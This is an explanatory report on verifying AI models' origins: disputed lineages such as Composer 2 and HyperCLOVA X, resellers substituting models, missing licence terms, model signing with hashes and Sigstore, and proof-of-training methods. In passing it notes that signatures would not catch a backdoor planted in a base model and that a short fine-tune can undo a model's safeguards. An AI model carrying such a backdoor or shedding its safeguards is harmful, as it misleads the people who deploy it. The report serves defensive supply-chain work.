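Most AI models reach users without anything like an organic import certificate. The developer describes the model's origin in a launch post, a contest entry or a field on a web page, and usually nobody checks the description first. Several of these descriptions have proved wrong or incomplete. In the documented cases, outsiders found the problem by examining the models' software, weights or answers, without using any signed attestation.

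### Composer 2's missing parent

Cursor, an American company, sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In March 2026 it launched its own model, Composer 2, without naming a base model. Within a day, a user found the name of another model, Kimi K2.5, in the traffic between the editor and Cursor's servers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, developed Kimi K2.5 and publishes its weights. After users pressed for an explanation, Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*.

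Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that the Kimi base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. He also said that Cursor was following the licence. Moonshot's Kimi account on X agreed, saying that Cursor used the model under "an authorized commercial partnership" with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Dataconomy reported that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss".

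Cursor omitted the model's origin but didn't forge any documents, and Moonshot approved of the use. Still, a customer whose employer bans Chinese models, much as some American states ban DeepSeek's app, couldn't have known that the ban might apply.

Robinson's quarter also measures only computing, so it doesn't show how much of Composer 2's skill came from Kimi. It means that for every 100 units of computing Moonshot used on Kimi, Cursor used about 300 more. Outsiders can't check the figure because it depends on the companies' own training records.

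Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. VentureBeat pointed out that any company building a specialised product on open weights faces the same choice, and that Chinese laboratories now supply many of the strongest candidates. Other products may well be built on undisclosed base models too.

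### "From scratch" in South Korea

In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a contest to build national AI models that would reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It chose five teams. Benchmark scores counted for 40% of the result, expert review for 35% and user tests for 25%, according to SemiAnalysis. The models also had to be independent. According to Digital Today, a modified foreign model would not qualify, however well it performed.

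One of the five was Naver Cloud, part of the company behind Korea's best-known search engine. Naver (2025) released its entry, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, on 29 December. By 6 January developers were pointing out that its vision encoder, which turns pictures into numbers the language model can use, closely matched the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* that they had measured a cosine similarity of 99.51%. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two long lists of numbers, and independently trained weights normally score close to zero. Naver admitted using the Qwen encoder.

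Naver defended its use of Qwen's encoder as a way to make the whole system efficient, and argued that people should distinguish the encoder from the parts Naver had developed itself (The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*). SemiAnalysis similarly defended Naver, noting that the encoders are separate neural networks. Naver also told the government that it had its own encoder and made minimal use of Qwen's. The Asia Business Daily reported that the government disregarded this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun.

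On 15 January 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT dropped Naver, although its model had cleared the benchmark hurdle, according to Digital Today. The ministry acknowledged that no licence restricted Naver's use of the encoders. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) explained that the ministry objected because Naver hadn't trained the model from newly initialised weights. Contestants could use open-source software, but they had to show that they had reset the weights and retrained them on their own data. Developers had argued about what "from scratch" meant, and anyone with the weights of both the contestant's model and its suspected source could partly test the ministry's definition. Upstage, another contestant, had faced a similar controversy before Naver did but stayed in the competition.

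Naver declined to try again, and the start-up Motif Technologies later joined the contest. In August the ministry eliminated Motif as well. Its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. Motif objected and demanded the detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*), but it didn't get its place back.

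By late September the government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation, but it decided to go ahead. In October the three remaining teams were in the third evaluation, and the ministry expected to pick two finalists in February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). A separate programme for frontier models, worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), is due to start a month later. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if that programme succeeds. The contest's definition of independence would then matter much less.

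### How much foreign content?

European olive oil labels address a similar problem with separate categories for blends. The seller of a blend gives up the national name but can still describe the oil honestly. The Korean contest had only pass and fail, so it had no category for a mostly Korean model with a declared foreign part.

A percentage limit would be harder to apply to models than to oil, because there is no agreed equivalent of the litre. Suppose 1 billion of a model's 33 billion weights belong to a borrowed vision encoder. By number of weights, the model is 3% foreign. By its ability to process images, it is close to 100% foreign, since it can't process them without the encoder. Cursor's quarter used a third measure, computing. The example model would meet a 10% limit on foreign content by the first measure but not by the second, and a developer would naturally pick the measure that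 gave the smallest number.

The ministry avoided this argument by allowing no borrowed weights. The rule is clear, but it treats a model with one borrowed part the same as an entirely foreign model. Comparing weights also wouldn't show that a team had trained a new model on a foreign model's answers.

### Disputes that volunteers opened

On 4 July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, saying it had not continued training another manufacturer's model (Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025)). The Decoder reported that the lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips.

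HonestAGI based its accusation on two pieces of evidence, according to Zhang (2025). Huawei's published code still contained a copyright notice naming the Qwen team, and a statistic describing the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). The notice suggests that Huawei reused some code, which is common and doesn't show that it reused weights. The correlation is more suspicious, but it compares how widely the values in each layer are spread, not the values themselves. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers, and the accusation remains unproven.

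Bin Adil and Aamir describe two earlier cases with clearer outcomes. In June 2024, a project called Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. That September, the developer of Reflection-70B promoted it as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, but volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up. They write that in each case someone with the right skills "happened to spend a weekend on it".

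The chance of detection therefore depends heavily on how much attention a model gets. Volunteers examined Naver's entry in about a week because it was in a national contest, but an obscure fine-tune might never attract anyone. Outsiders also need evidence to examine. Cursor did not release Composer 2's weights, so if it had renamed the model in its traffic, users might not have discovered its origin. The known cases probably reflect which models outsiders can inspect more than which developers make false claims.

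### Resold access

Many customers use models through an online service that charges by the amount of text, so they receive answers but never the weights. Some resellers offer the best-known models at a discount, or in countries where the owners don't sell them, and the buyer sees only a model's name and a price.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025 they audited three of the popular ones, requesting eight models from each. They used software to compare each service's answers to set questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations of reseller and model (46%), the closest match was not the model requested.

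The 11 mismatches vary in seriousness. In four, the answers looked like those of another company's model. For example, "GPT-5" from two resellers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The other seven matched a related model from the same company, such as a different version. In two of those seven, the related model was larger than the one on sale. A dishonest seller would have little reason to supply a larger model, so those two may be errors of the test.

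Zhang and colleagues measured the test's error rates on six services they set up themselves, three honest and three that secretly swapped models. The test wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the swaps. With the survey correction used earlier for honey, a 45.83% failure rate would mean that about 47% of the combinations were false, so chance errors at the measured rates can't explain the result.

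The test can still name the wrong substitute. The two services whose "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition. GLM-4-9B is unlikely to come that close, since Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored about 3% on the same problems. The services were probably running something stronger, perhaps even GPT-5 with different settings. Zhang and colleagues say that a match is evidence of substitution but not proof, and they don't extend the results to the other 14 services.

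A correct model name didn't guarantee the usual quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash from all three resellers matched the real model, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

Price had no detectable relationship with lost accuracy across 24 combinations, though that is too few to rule out a modest one. One reseller charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o mini, but the answers it returned matched those of Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights anyone can download.

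Some other resellers have added "model verification passed" badges to their pricing pages. The badges are the closest thing to an attestation in any of these cases, but buyers can't verify them. Only one of the 17 services had a valid company registration, and four had closed before the researchers finished writing.

### Blank fields and wrong parents

Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open-weight models, hosts more than three million of them. Developers can list a model's base model on its page, but the site doesn't verify what they enter. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the records of 1,922,385 models in August 2025. Developers had named a base model for only 29.6% of them and any training data for 7.1%. Some blanks are correct, because a model trained from scratch has no base model, but most open language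 models are built from others.

More popular models have better records. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to compile the published details of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into standard inventories. The inventories listed a licence for 73% of the models and training datasets for 39%. These figures measure whether developers filled in the fields, not whether the entries were true.

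In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) tested the entries by comparing the weights of 101 models with those of their named parents. Two resembled their named parents no more than unrelated models do. The sample wasn't random, and even in a random sample, two out of 101 would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 7%. One of the two may also be a false alarm, because its name suggests that it is half the size of its named parent, and removing weights from a model can hide real descent.

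Several other models did resemble the parent they named but matched a different model far better. Eight came from one project and named Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, the version that Alibaba had trained further to follow instructions. Their weights differed from that version by about 9.5%, but from the earlier base version by only about 0.09%. Ritch doesn't declare these entries wrong, but they look like careless choices between related models. The mistake wouldn't matter to someone asking which country the model came from, but it could matter to someone relying on a safety evaluation, because models usually learn to refuse harmful requests during that kind of further training.

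Even specialists can misidentify a model's parent. Ritch found that a published set of related models, which researchers had assembled to evaluate lineage tests, listed Qwen2.5-7B as the parent of an Nvidia model whose own page lists a different parent.

### Licence terms that disappear

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training data, reported in its early work that many datasets had no clear licence information and that some permissive licence labels contradicted the original sources. Newer studies trace licences beyond datasets, into models and the applications that use them.

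Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined 362,424 links between a model and an application that used it. In 128,568 of them (35.5%), the application's licence conflicted with the model's, almost always because it dropped the model's restrictions. In about 85% of these conflicts, a permissive software licence replaced one written for AI models, which often forbids certain uses. When the researchers applied the European Commission's compatibility table, which doesn't cover AI licences well, the conflict rate fell to 3.2%.

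The 35.5% figure measures how often a user reading the application's licence would not learn about the model's restrictions. It isn't a count of broken laws. The researchers looked for Python programs that load a model by name, and such a program may contain no copy of the model. Whether the model's terms then restrict the licence of the program's own code is a legal question.

Licence terms also disappear between a model and its descendants. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include a copy of the terms, and it forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), descendants of Gemma that carry a different licence most often carry Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains these conditions. This is like a trader relabelling mass-balance soy as segregated soy, which is a stronger claim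 than the supplier made.

Even when a model's permissive label is correct, the licence text and copyright notice are usually missing. Permissive licences let people reuse a work on condition that they keep both with it. Of 4,077 models with such labels in the study by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 95.8% didn't include the licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub. Adding a licence file is quick and free, so habit is a more likely explanation than fraud.

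## What does a signed record of a model's history establish?

Security engineers want each AI model to come with a signed record of its history, so that buyers do not have to rely on a launch post or an unchecked web form. They have borrowed the tools from ordinary software, where companies have long signed their updates. These tools depend on hashes and digital signatures.

### Hashes and signatures

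The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, called its hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A buyer who has the correct hash can check a 60-gigabyte model by computing its hash and comparing the two. Someone who has only the hash can't work out what the file contains.

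An attacker who swaps a file can also swap a hash published next to it, so the developer signs the hash. Signing uses a private key, which the developer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. In a toy version of RSA, one of the older methods, suppose the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. To sign, the developer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. To check the signature, the buyer raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the check fails.

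A forger would need the private key. In the toy example, anyone can work out the key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has factored.

The buyer also has to know whose key made the signature. In the traditional workflow, which *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes, the user downloads the software and the public key and then checks the signature. If the software and key come from the same website, an attacker who controls the site can replace both. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) lists the options for signing a model, which differ in how well they identify the signer. A bare key has no name attached, and a self-signed certificate carries whatever name its maker typed in. A certificate from a recognised authority is better because the authority has vouched for the name.

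Sigstore, a free signing service, ties the signature to the developer's login instead of to a long-lived key that the developer could lose. The developer logs in with a work or email account and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains.

### One model through the pipeline

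Take the health company from the earlier example, which fine-tunes a laboratory's model A on clinical notes to make model B. A hospital then wants to run B. In a fully signed pipeline, this is what would happen:

1. The company downloads A, checks the laboratory's signature and notes A's hash.
2. It hashes the clinical notes, both before and after cleaning them, and the training script.
3. It trains the model and records the settings, the software versions, the type of processor, and the start and end times.
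4. It hashes every file that makes up B and lists the hashes in a *manifest*.
5. It writes a statement that ties the record to the hashes in the manifest, and signs it through Sigstore, which enters the signature in the public log.
6. Before loading B, the hospital checks that the signer is one it trusts, verifies the signature and recomputes the hashes. It then compares the record with its own rules, which might exclude certain base models.

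The entries in step 3 come from the training claims that Tan and colleagues want developers to record. The company hashes the notes twice because cleaning them produces a different dataset, and a careless or malicious labeller can do damage at that stage. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), recommends tracking each such change.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, recommends the manifest in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Hashing the files separately lets several processors share the work, and a user who needs only some of the files can check just those. If one processor core hashes a gigabyte a second, a 60-gigabyte model takes only a minute, or about six seconds on ten cores.

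Timing matters more, because an insider could alter B after training ends and before the company publishes it. CoSAI therefore advises signing B as early as possible and again at publication. It also advises the hospital to verify B both after downloading it and just before loading it, since B could be altered in between.

The hash ties the record to one exact set of files, whereas nothing in Randy Constant's organic certificate identified his grain. If someone attached B's record to another model, the hospital's check would fail.

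The same strictness means the record stops matching after any change, even a harmless conversion to a smaller file format. Whoever makes the change has to sign a new record that refers to the old one. In the earlier example, a hobbyist merges B with a sibling model to make C, and a start-up trains D on C's answers. If the hobbyist signs nothing, the trail from C back to B is lost. The start-up can hash its million answers and sign a truthful record of D's training, but the hash identifies only the file of answers. The health company and the laboratory don't appear in D's record unless the start-up chooses to write down where the answers came from.

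### The formats and who uses them

Several overlapping schemes cover parts of this pipeline.

| Scheme | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) | A manifest of a model's files with one signature over the whole list |
| Sigstore | Certificates tied to a login, and a public log of signatures |
| in-toto | A standard form for statements that tie claims to a file's hash |
| SLSA | Graded requirements for recording how software was built |
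| SPDX and CycloneDX | Standard forms for a bill of materials, which lists a product's components |

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) introduced its Model Signing specification (OMS) in June 2025. An OMS signature covers a model's weights, configuration and other files together, and is kept in a separate file so that nobody has to repackage the model (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). OMS uses the in-toto format for the manifest and accepts Sigstore certificates as well as older kinds of key.

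Large companies have started signing their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs every version of its Granite 4.0 models that it puts on Hugging Face, and Red Hat signs the models it has validated for customers. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial by Google and Kaggle, a site that hosts models, in which Kaggle automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's account.

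Kaggle's design responds to an earlier failure. Hugging Face had long let developers sign their uploads with their own keys, but few did, probably because managing keys is tedious and slows the upload (Chaudhuri and colleagues). There seems to be no count of how many open models are signed today. In October 2026 two Dell engineers, Sun and Evans (2026), told an OpenSSF conference that AI models "remain outside established provenance frameworks". They listed unsigned models among the gaps and demonstrated a pipeline that detected stages run without verification or in the wrong order.

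Most signatures in use probably cover much less than the pipeline above. The 2025 version of OMS reserved a section for extra fields but did not yet support them. Maruseac and colleagues hoped to add training data sources and the hardware used. So NVIDIA's signature lets a customer confirm that NVIDIA released these exact files, but not what NVIDIA trained the model on.

Bills of materials can include such facts. CycloneDX has a version for machine learning, and Tan and colleagues would use it to list a model's file formats, any code that comes with the weights, and the results of security scans. But a bill can only be as accurate as the information it is compiled from. The program that Erfan and colleagues used reads a model's public Hugging Face page, so if that page named the wrong parent, the bill would repeat the error and still be valid.

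### Letting in only what verifies

A record protects a hospital only if somebody refuses the models that fail the checks. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks every model, dataset and software package before it enters a company's systems, then allows it, blocks it or quarantines it for human review. The gate verifies signatures where they exist, scans for malicious code and requires file formats that can't run a program when opened. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a file format that can run code on loading. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. If the company loads the model in an isolated test environment and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it.

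The proposal is a position paper with a plan for testing the gate, and it does not yet measure the gate's accuracy or the delay it adds. Tan and colleagues would try the gate on a compromised software package, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors, and measure the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. A gate that quarantined everything unsigned would do very well on that measure, so the rate at which it stops harmless models, which they also plan to measure, will be more revealing. Suppose a company brings in 100 models a month, 90 of them unsigned, and a reviewer needs half an hour for each unsigned model. That is 45 hours of work a month, and after a few months the reviewer may start approving models without checking them properly.

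None of the planned tests involves a developer who signs a false statement about a model's history in its own name. That model would pass the gate's signature check.

### A claim and its claimant

CoSAI recommends the *claimant model*, in which every entry in a record is a claim by somebody. A claim may concern a file's integrity ("model X has this hash"), its provenance ("somebody made model X by process P from inputs I") or some other property, such as a test score. CoSAI's template for each kind of claim ends with "as attested by identity A". A consumer first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature. If the claim later proves false, the consumer trusts A less.

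Verifying a signature gives a consumer reason to believe an attestation only if they were right to trust the signer. CoSAI's statement that consumers "can believe the information contained in the attestation" once the signature checks out depends on this condition. Suppose 100 developers sign statements that they trained on no pirated books, and ten of them are lying. A buyer who verifies all 100 signatures still can't tell which ten statements are false.

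Trusting liars less works well as a remedy when buyers can test the claims. If a developer overstates a benchmark score, somebody will rerun the benchmark, but a false statement about training data may never be discovered.

Users have to decide whose signature to trust even when the signers are honest, because a valid signature shows only that somebody signed. IBM therefore gives users the exact email address that should appear as the signer of its Granite models. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of software packages, describes three ways that SLSA offers for deciding what to expect. The producer can announce it, the software's source code can contain it, or the user can accept the first version and check later ones for changes. The last method is the easiest but gives no protection if the first version was bad.

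A signature can help an honest producer in court by showing that a fault entered after the producer released the model. But if a producer signed a false record, the other side can use that signed, dated record as evidence against it. CoSAI's further argument that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" therefore seems backwards.

That document is probably the most useful thing a signature adds to a claim nobody can test. If a court later orders the health company to hand over its training data, an expert can hash the data and compare the result with the signed record, so the company can't substitute a cleaner set undetected. This works only if the company has kept the data, and a match wouldn't show that the company trained the model on it. Showing that would take evidence about the training run.

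### What the hospital's checks would catch

| What happens | Result of the checks |
|---|---|
| A hacker replaces B's weights on the download site | The hashes don't match |
| Somebody edits the record after the company signed it | The signature fails |
| Somebody attaches B's record to another model | The hashes don't match |
| The company denies that it issued the record | The certificate and log point to its account |
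| The company enters a false source for the notes | Everything passes |
| The company leaves out one of its datasets | Everything passes |
| The laboratory had planted a backdoor in A | Everything passes |
| An intruder alters B before the company signs it | Everything passes |
| An intruder signs with the company's account | Everything passes |

The first four rows cover real dangers. A buyer no longer needs to trust the sites that store and forward the model, and the public log makes past records hard to alter. The Shenzhen certifier that altered its data during a regulator's investigation would have had trouble hiding the changes if outsiders had held a log of the original entries. A log wouldn't have stopped the auditors in Gujarat, who wrote down a passing number on the day.

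The last two rows are realistic. In 2020 intruders hid malware in the update process of SolarWinds, which sells network software, and the malware reached thousands of companies and the US government. SolarWinds signed the infected updates itself, so customers who checked the signature found it valid. Sigstore's log lets a company see that a rogue insider has released a model as if the company had signed it, but only if someone at the company is watching the log. The log doesn't prevent the release, although the Sigstore project says it does.

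### Mangoes, pork and the blockchain

The food trade has worked on tamper-evident records for years. In October 2016 Walmart and IBM announced two trials of a blockchain, a ledger shared among several companies in which each block of entries contains the hash of the previous block, so that any change to an old entry can be detected. One traced mangoes to Walmart's American shops and the other traced pork to its shops in China.

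Walmart's head of food safety, Frank Yiannas, bought a packet of sliced mangoes and asked his staff which farm they came from. Phoning and emailing suppliers took almost seven days. With the blockchain, tracing the mangoes took 2.2 seconds, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *How Walmart brought unprecedented transparency to the food supply chain*. The comparison overstates the improvement, since the seven days included finding the records, while the 2.2 seconds was the time to look up what suppliers had already entered on a web page. But the speed is still useful, because when investigators can't identify the farm during an outbreak, shops may have to throw out a whole region's lettuce.

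The blockchain did less in the pork trial, which dealt with authenticity. The ledger would show any later changes to the certificates suppliers uploaded, but a supplier could upload a forged one in the same way. *Blockchain Systems in Food Supply Chains* (Danese and Romano, 2025) notes that Walmart's system took its data from manual entry and sensors and involved no outside certifiers. Walmart didn't treat the ledger as a replacement for certifiers. It kept requiring a food safety certificate from its leafy greens suppliers when it told them to join the blockchain in 2018.

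A blockchain preserves false entries as well as true ones. Powell, Foth and colleagues, who worked on a project to trace Australian beef to China, warned in *Garbage In Garbage Out* (2021) that the data on a blockchain "may simply be immutable garbage". In the Institute of Food Technologists' *Verifying Supply Chain Data*, Thomas Burke repeats a common joke that blockchain turns a lie into "a verified lie". The consortium for San Daniele ham, whose suppliers had used pigs of the wrong breed, has an early project to trace each ham from the birth of the piglet. If a farmer enters the wrong breed, the error will stay in the ledger and pass to the slaughterhouse, the curer and the shop.

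Something other than false data seems to have stopped these projects from growing, though. PYMNTS's *Walmart Puts Pricey Blockchain Food Tracking Platform On Ice* reported that many small farmers struggled to join Walmart's platform, which added only one product in four years. TradeLens, a blockchain for shipping documents run by IBM and the shipping company Maersk, closed in early 2023 because too few firms cooperated. That September, IBM's food ledger became part of another company's product for meeting federal traceability rules, according to Produce Processing's *iFoodDS and IBM launch solution to help with FSMA 204* (2023). The EU CAP Network, which shares findings from European farm research, reports that many such projects reach a prototype and are "not heard from again". Danese and Romano write that most of those that survive are still small.

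Signing a model takes one command, so AI developers face much less of that burden than mango growers did. Their burden is recording every dataset and every change to it. The small developers between the big laboratories and the final product could end up in the same position as the mango growers if buyers ask for full histories that these developers can't keep.

Walmart kept its fast tracing after it stopped relying on a blockchain. It now asks all its food suppliers for electronic shipping notices and standard barcodes, and its rules don't mention a blockchain. Yiannas had thought a shared ledger was essential because the central databases Walmart tried earlier had never grown. Common data formats and pressure from a powerful buyer now seem to have been the main reasons tracing became faster.

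The new system also checks some of what suppliers enter. Healthcare Packaging's *Walmart* describes cameras at Walmart's warehouses that read the label on each arriving case and compare it with the shipping notice. This catches a missing or mislabelled case, but it can't catch lettuce from the wrong farm, because the supplier wrote both the label and the notice.

To catch false entries, Burke proposes checking them against independent sources, such as satellite data or an authority that sees many companies' records. He also suggests letting sensors write to the record directly, so that nobody can type in false data. The buyer then has to trust that the sensor works and that nobody has tampered with it.

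## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A signed record preserves a developer's account of a training run, but that account may be wrong. Nobody can go back and watch how a farm sprayed its crops last spring, but training is a calculation that anyone with the same inputs and enough computers can repeat.

Researchers are working on three ways to check how a model was trained. The developer can save snapshots of the model during training, so that a verifier can re-run the stretches between them. The developer can instead produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Or the developer can train the model inside trusted hardware, a processor that runs code in isolation and signs a report of what it ran.

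### Re-running parts of the training

In each step of a training run, the program adjusts the model's weights using one batch of examples. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning*, in which the developer keeps a history of these steps as evidence. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes this history as a series of checkpoints. Each checkpoint holds the weights at that moment, a list of the examples that led to them, and the state of the optimizer, the part of the program that uses recent changes to size the next one. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains on the listed examples and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two differ too much, the verifier rejects the history.

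Repeating everything would cost as much as the original training, so verifiers take samples, and the developer must not know in advance which ones. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, works in this order:

1. The scientist divides the run into segments of a fixed number of steps.
2. After each full pass through the data, the scientist hashes the checkpoints from that pass, hashes those hashes together until one remains, and publishes the last one on a ledger.
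3. The verifier picks segments using a random number that didn't exist when the scientist published the hash, such as the hash of the ledger's next block.
4. The scientist keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest to save space.
5. The verifier confirms that the kept segments match the published hash, re-runs them and measures how far each result lands from the recorded one.

The structure in step 2 is a *Merkle tree*. If it combines 1,024 checkpoints in pairs, the scientist needs to supply only ten other hashes to show that the published hash covers a particular checkpoint.

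The sampling works much like the back-checks in Gujarat, where engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. How well it works depends on how much of the history is false. If the verifier re-runs each segment with probability *q*, and *f* segments are false, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*f*

If the verifier re-runs 5% of segments and one segment is false, the chance of catching it is 5%. If 60 are false, the chance of missing all of them is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the verifier catches at least one about 95% of the time.

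Sampling therefore suits long runs, in which a single false segment usually changes little. It suits fine-tuning less well, because a short run can undo a model's safeguards. But fine-tuning also takes much less compute, so the verifier can often repeat all of it.

For the largest models, re-running even a sample of the training is expensive. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) assumes a training budget of $100 million for a model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Re-running 5% of the training would cost about $5 million. One snapshot of such a model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the weights from 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. The paper describes that as modest next to the storage such a cluster already has, but a run has far more than 100 steps.

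### Why two honest runs differ

An honest re-run of training rarely gives exactly the recorded numbers, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a processor keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI training, add many numbers in parallel in an order that can change from run to run, and millions of such differences add up.

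*SciCheck* handles this by allowing a small difference, measured relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. As with the limits in the honey tests, a tight allowance rejects some honest runs and a loose one passes some false ones.

Developers can instead make the GPUs add in the same order every time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed training of a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. A fixed order is harder to achieve when developers split each layer across several chips, as is common for large models, and it can reduce the bandwidth between those chips by 64% to 89%.

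Exact repeatability would also allow a simpler check, in which a customer has several companies run the same training and a referee settles any disagreement. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that this needs only one of the companies to be honest, but it gives the public nothing to verify.

### Which data went in?

The 2021 scheme checks that each checkpoint follows from the last. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) has a goal closer to the lineage claims in this report. It defines *proof-of-training-data* as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights.

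"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) contributes two tools. With the first, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. If the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, the verifier can regenerate both. The second tool uses the fact that a model does unusually well for a while on examples it has just seen in training. A verifier can test whether a checkpoint shows this effect for the examples that the training history lists just before it. This test only requires running the model, which takes much less computation than training it. The paper's procedures caught all the attacks then known from research on proof-of-learning.

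The method needs the data in advance, though. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that it doesn't fit reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts at a task become its training data.

The second tool also misses additions. If a developer trains on undeclared data as well as everything declared, the declared examples still leave their traces. In food terms, the test can show that the listed ingredients went in, but it can't rule out others. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) inserted undeclared sequences into training runs and found that the statistical check couldn't reliably detect them.

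Their own system records every training step as it happens. For each step, it saves a hash of the data, a hash of the optimizer's state and a fingerprint of the weights. Each entry depends on the one before, as in a blockchain. The fingerprint is computed by multiplying the weights by a fixed set of random directions, which is quick enough to do at every step. Tampering with the weights either changes the fingerprint or requires changing a great many weights, which the replays are likely to catch.

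The recorder picks 1% of the steps at random and replays each immediately, while the earlier weights are still in memory, so the developer doesn't have to store checkpoints. With the recorder, training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. By the formula above, replaying 1% of the steps gives a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsifies about 300 steps.

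The weak point is that the recorder runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't extract the code or forge the recorder's behaviour. This protection may be good enough for the public leaderboard of research models they have launched, but a company defending a copyright case would have a much stronger reason to break it.

A transcript also doesn't show what happened before its first checkpoint. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* describes a developer who trains on a private dataset first, then starts the recorded run from the resulting weights. A committed seed prevents this for models trained from random weights, because the verifier can regenerate the starting weights. A fine-tuned model starts from somebody else's weights, so its transcript is only as complete as the record of its base model. And if the developer has labelled a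 pirated library as licensed, every segment will still replay correctly, because the training program processes the data the same way under either label.

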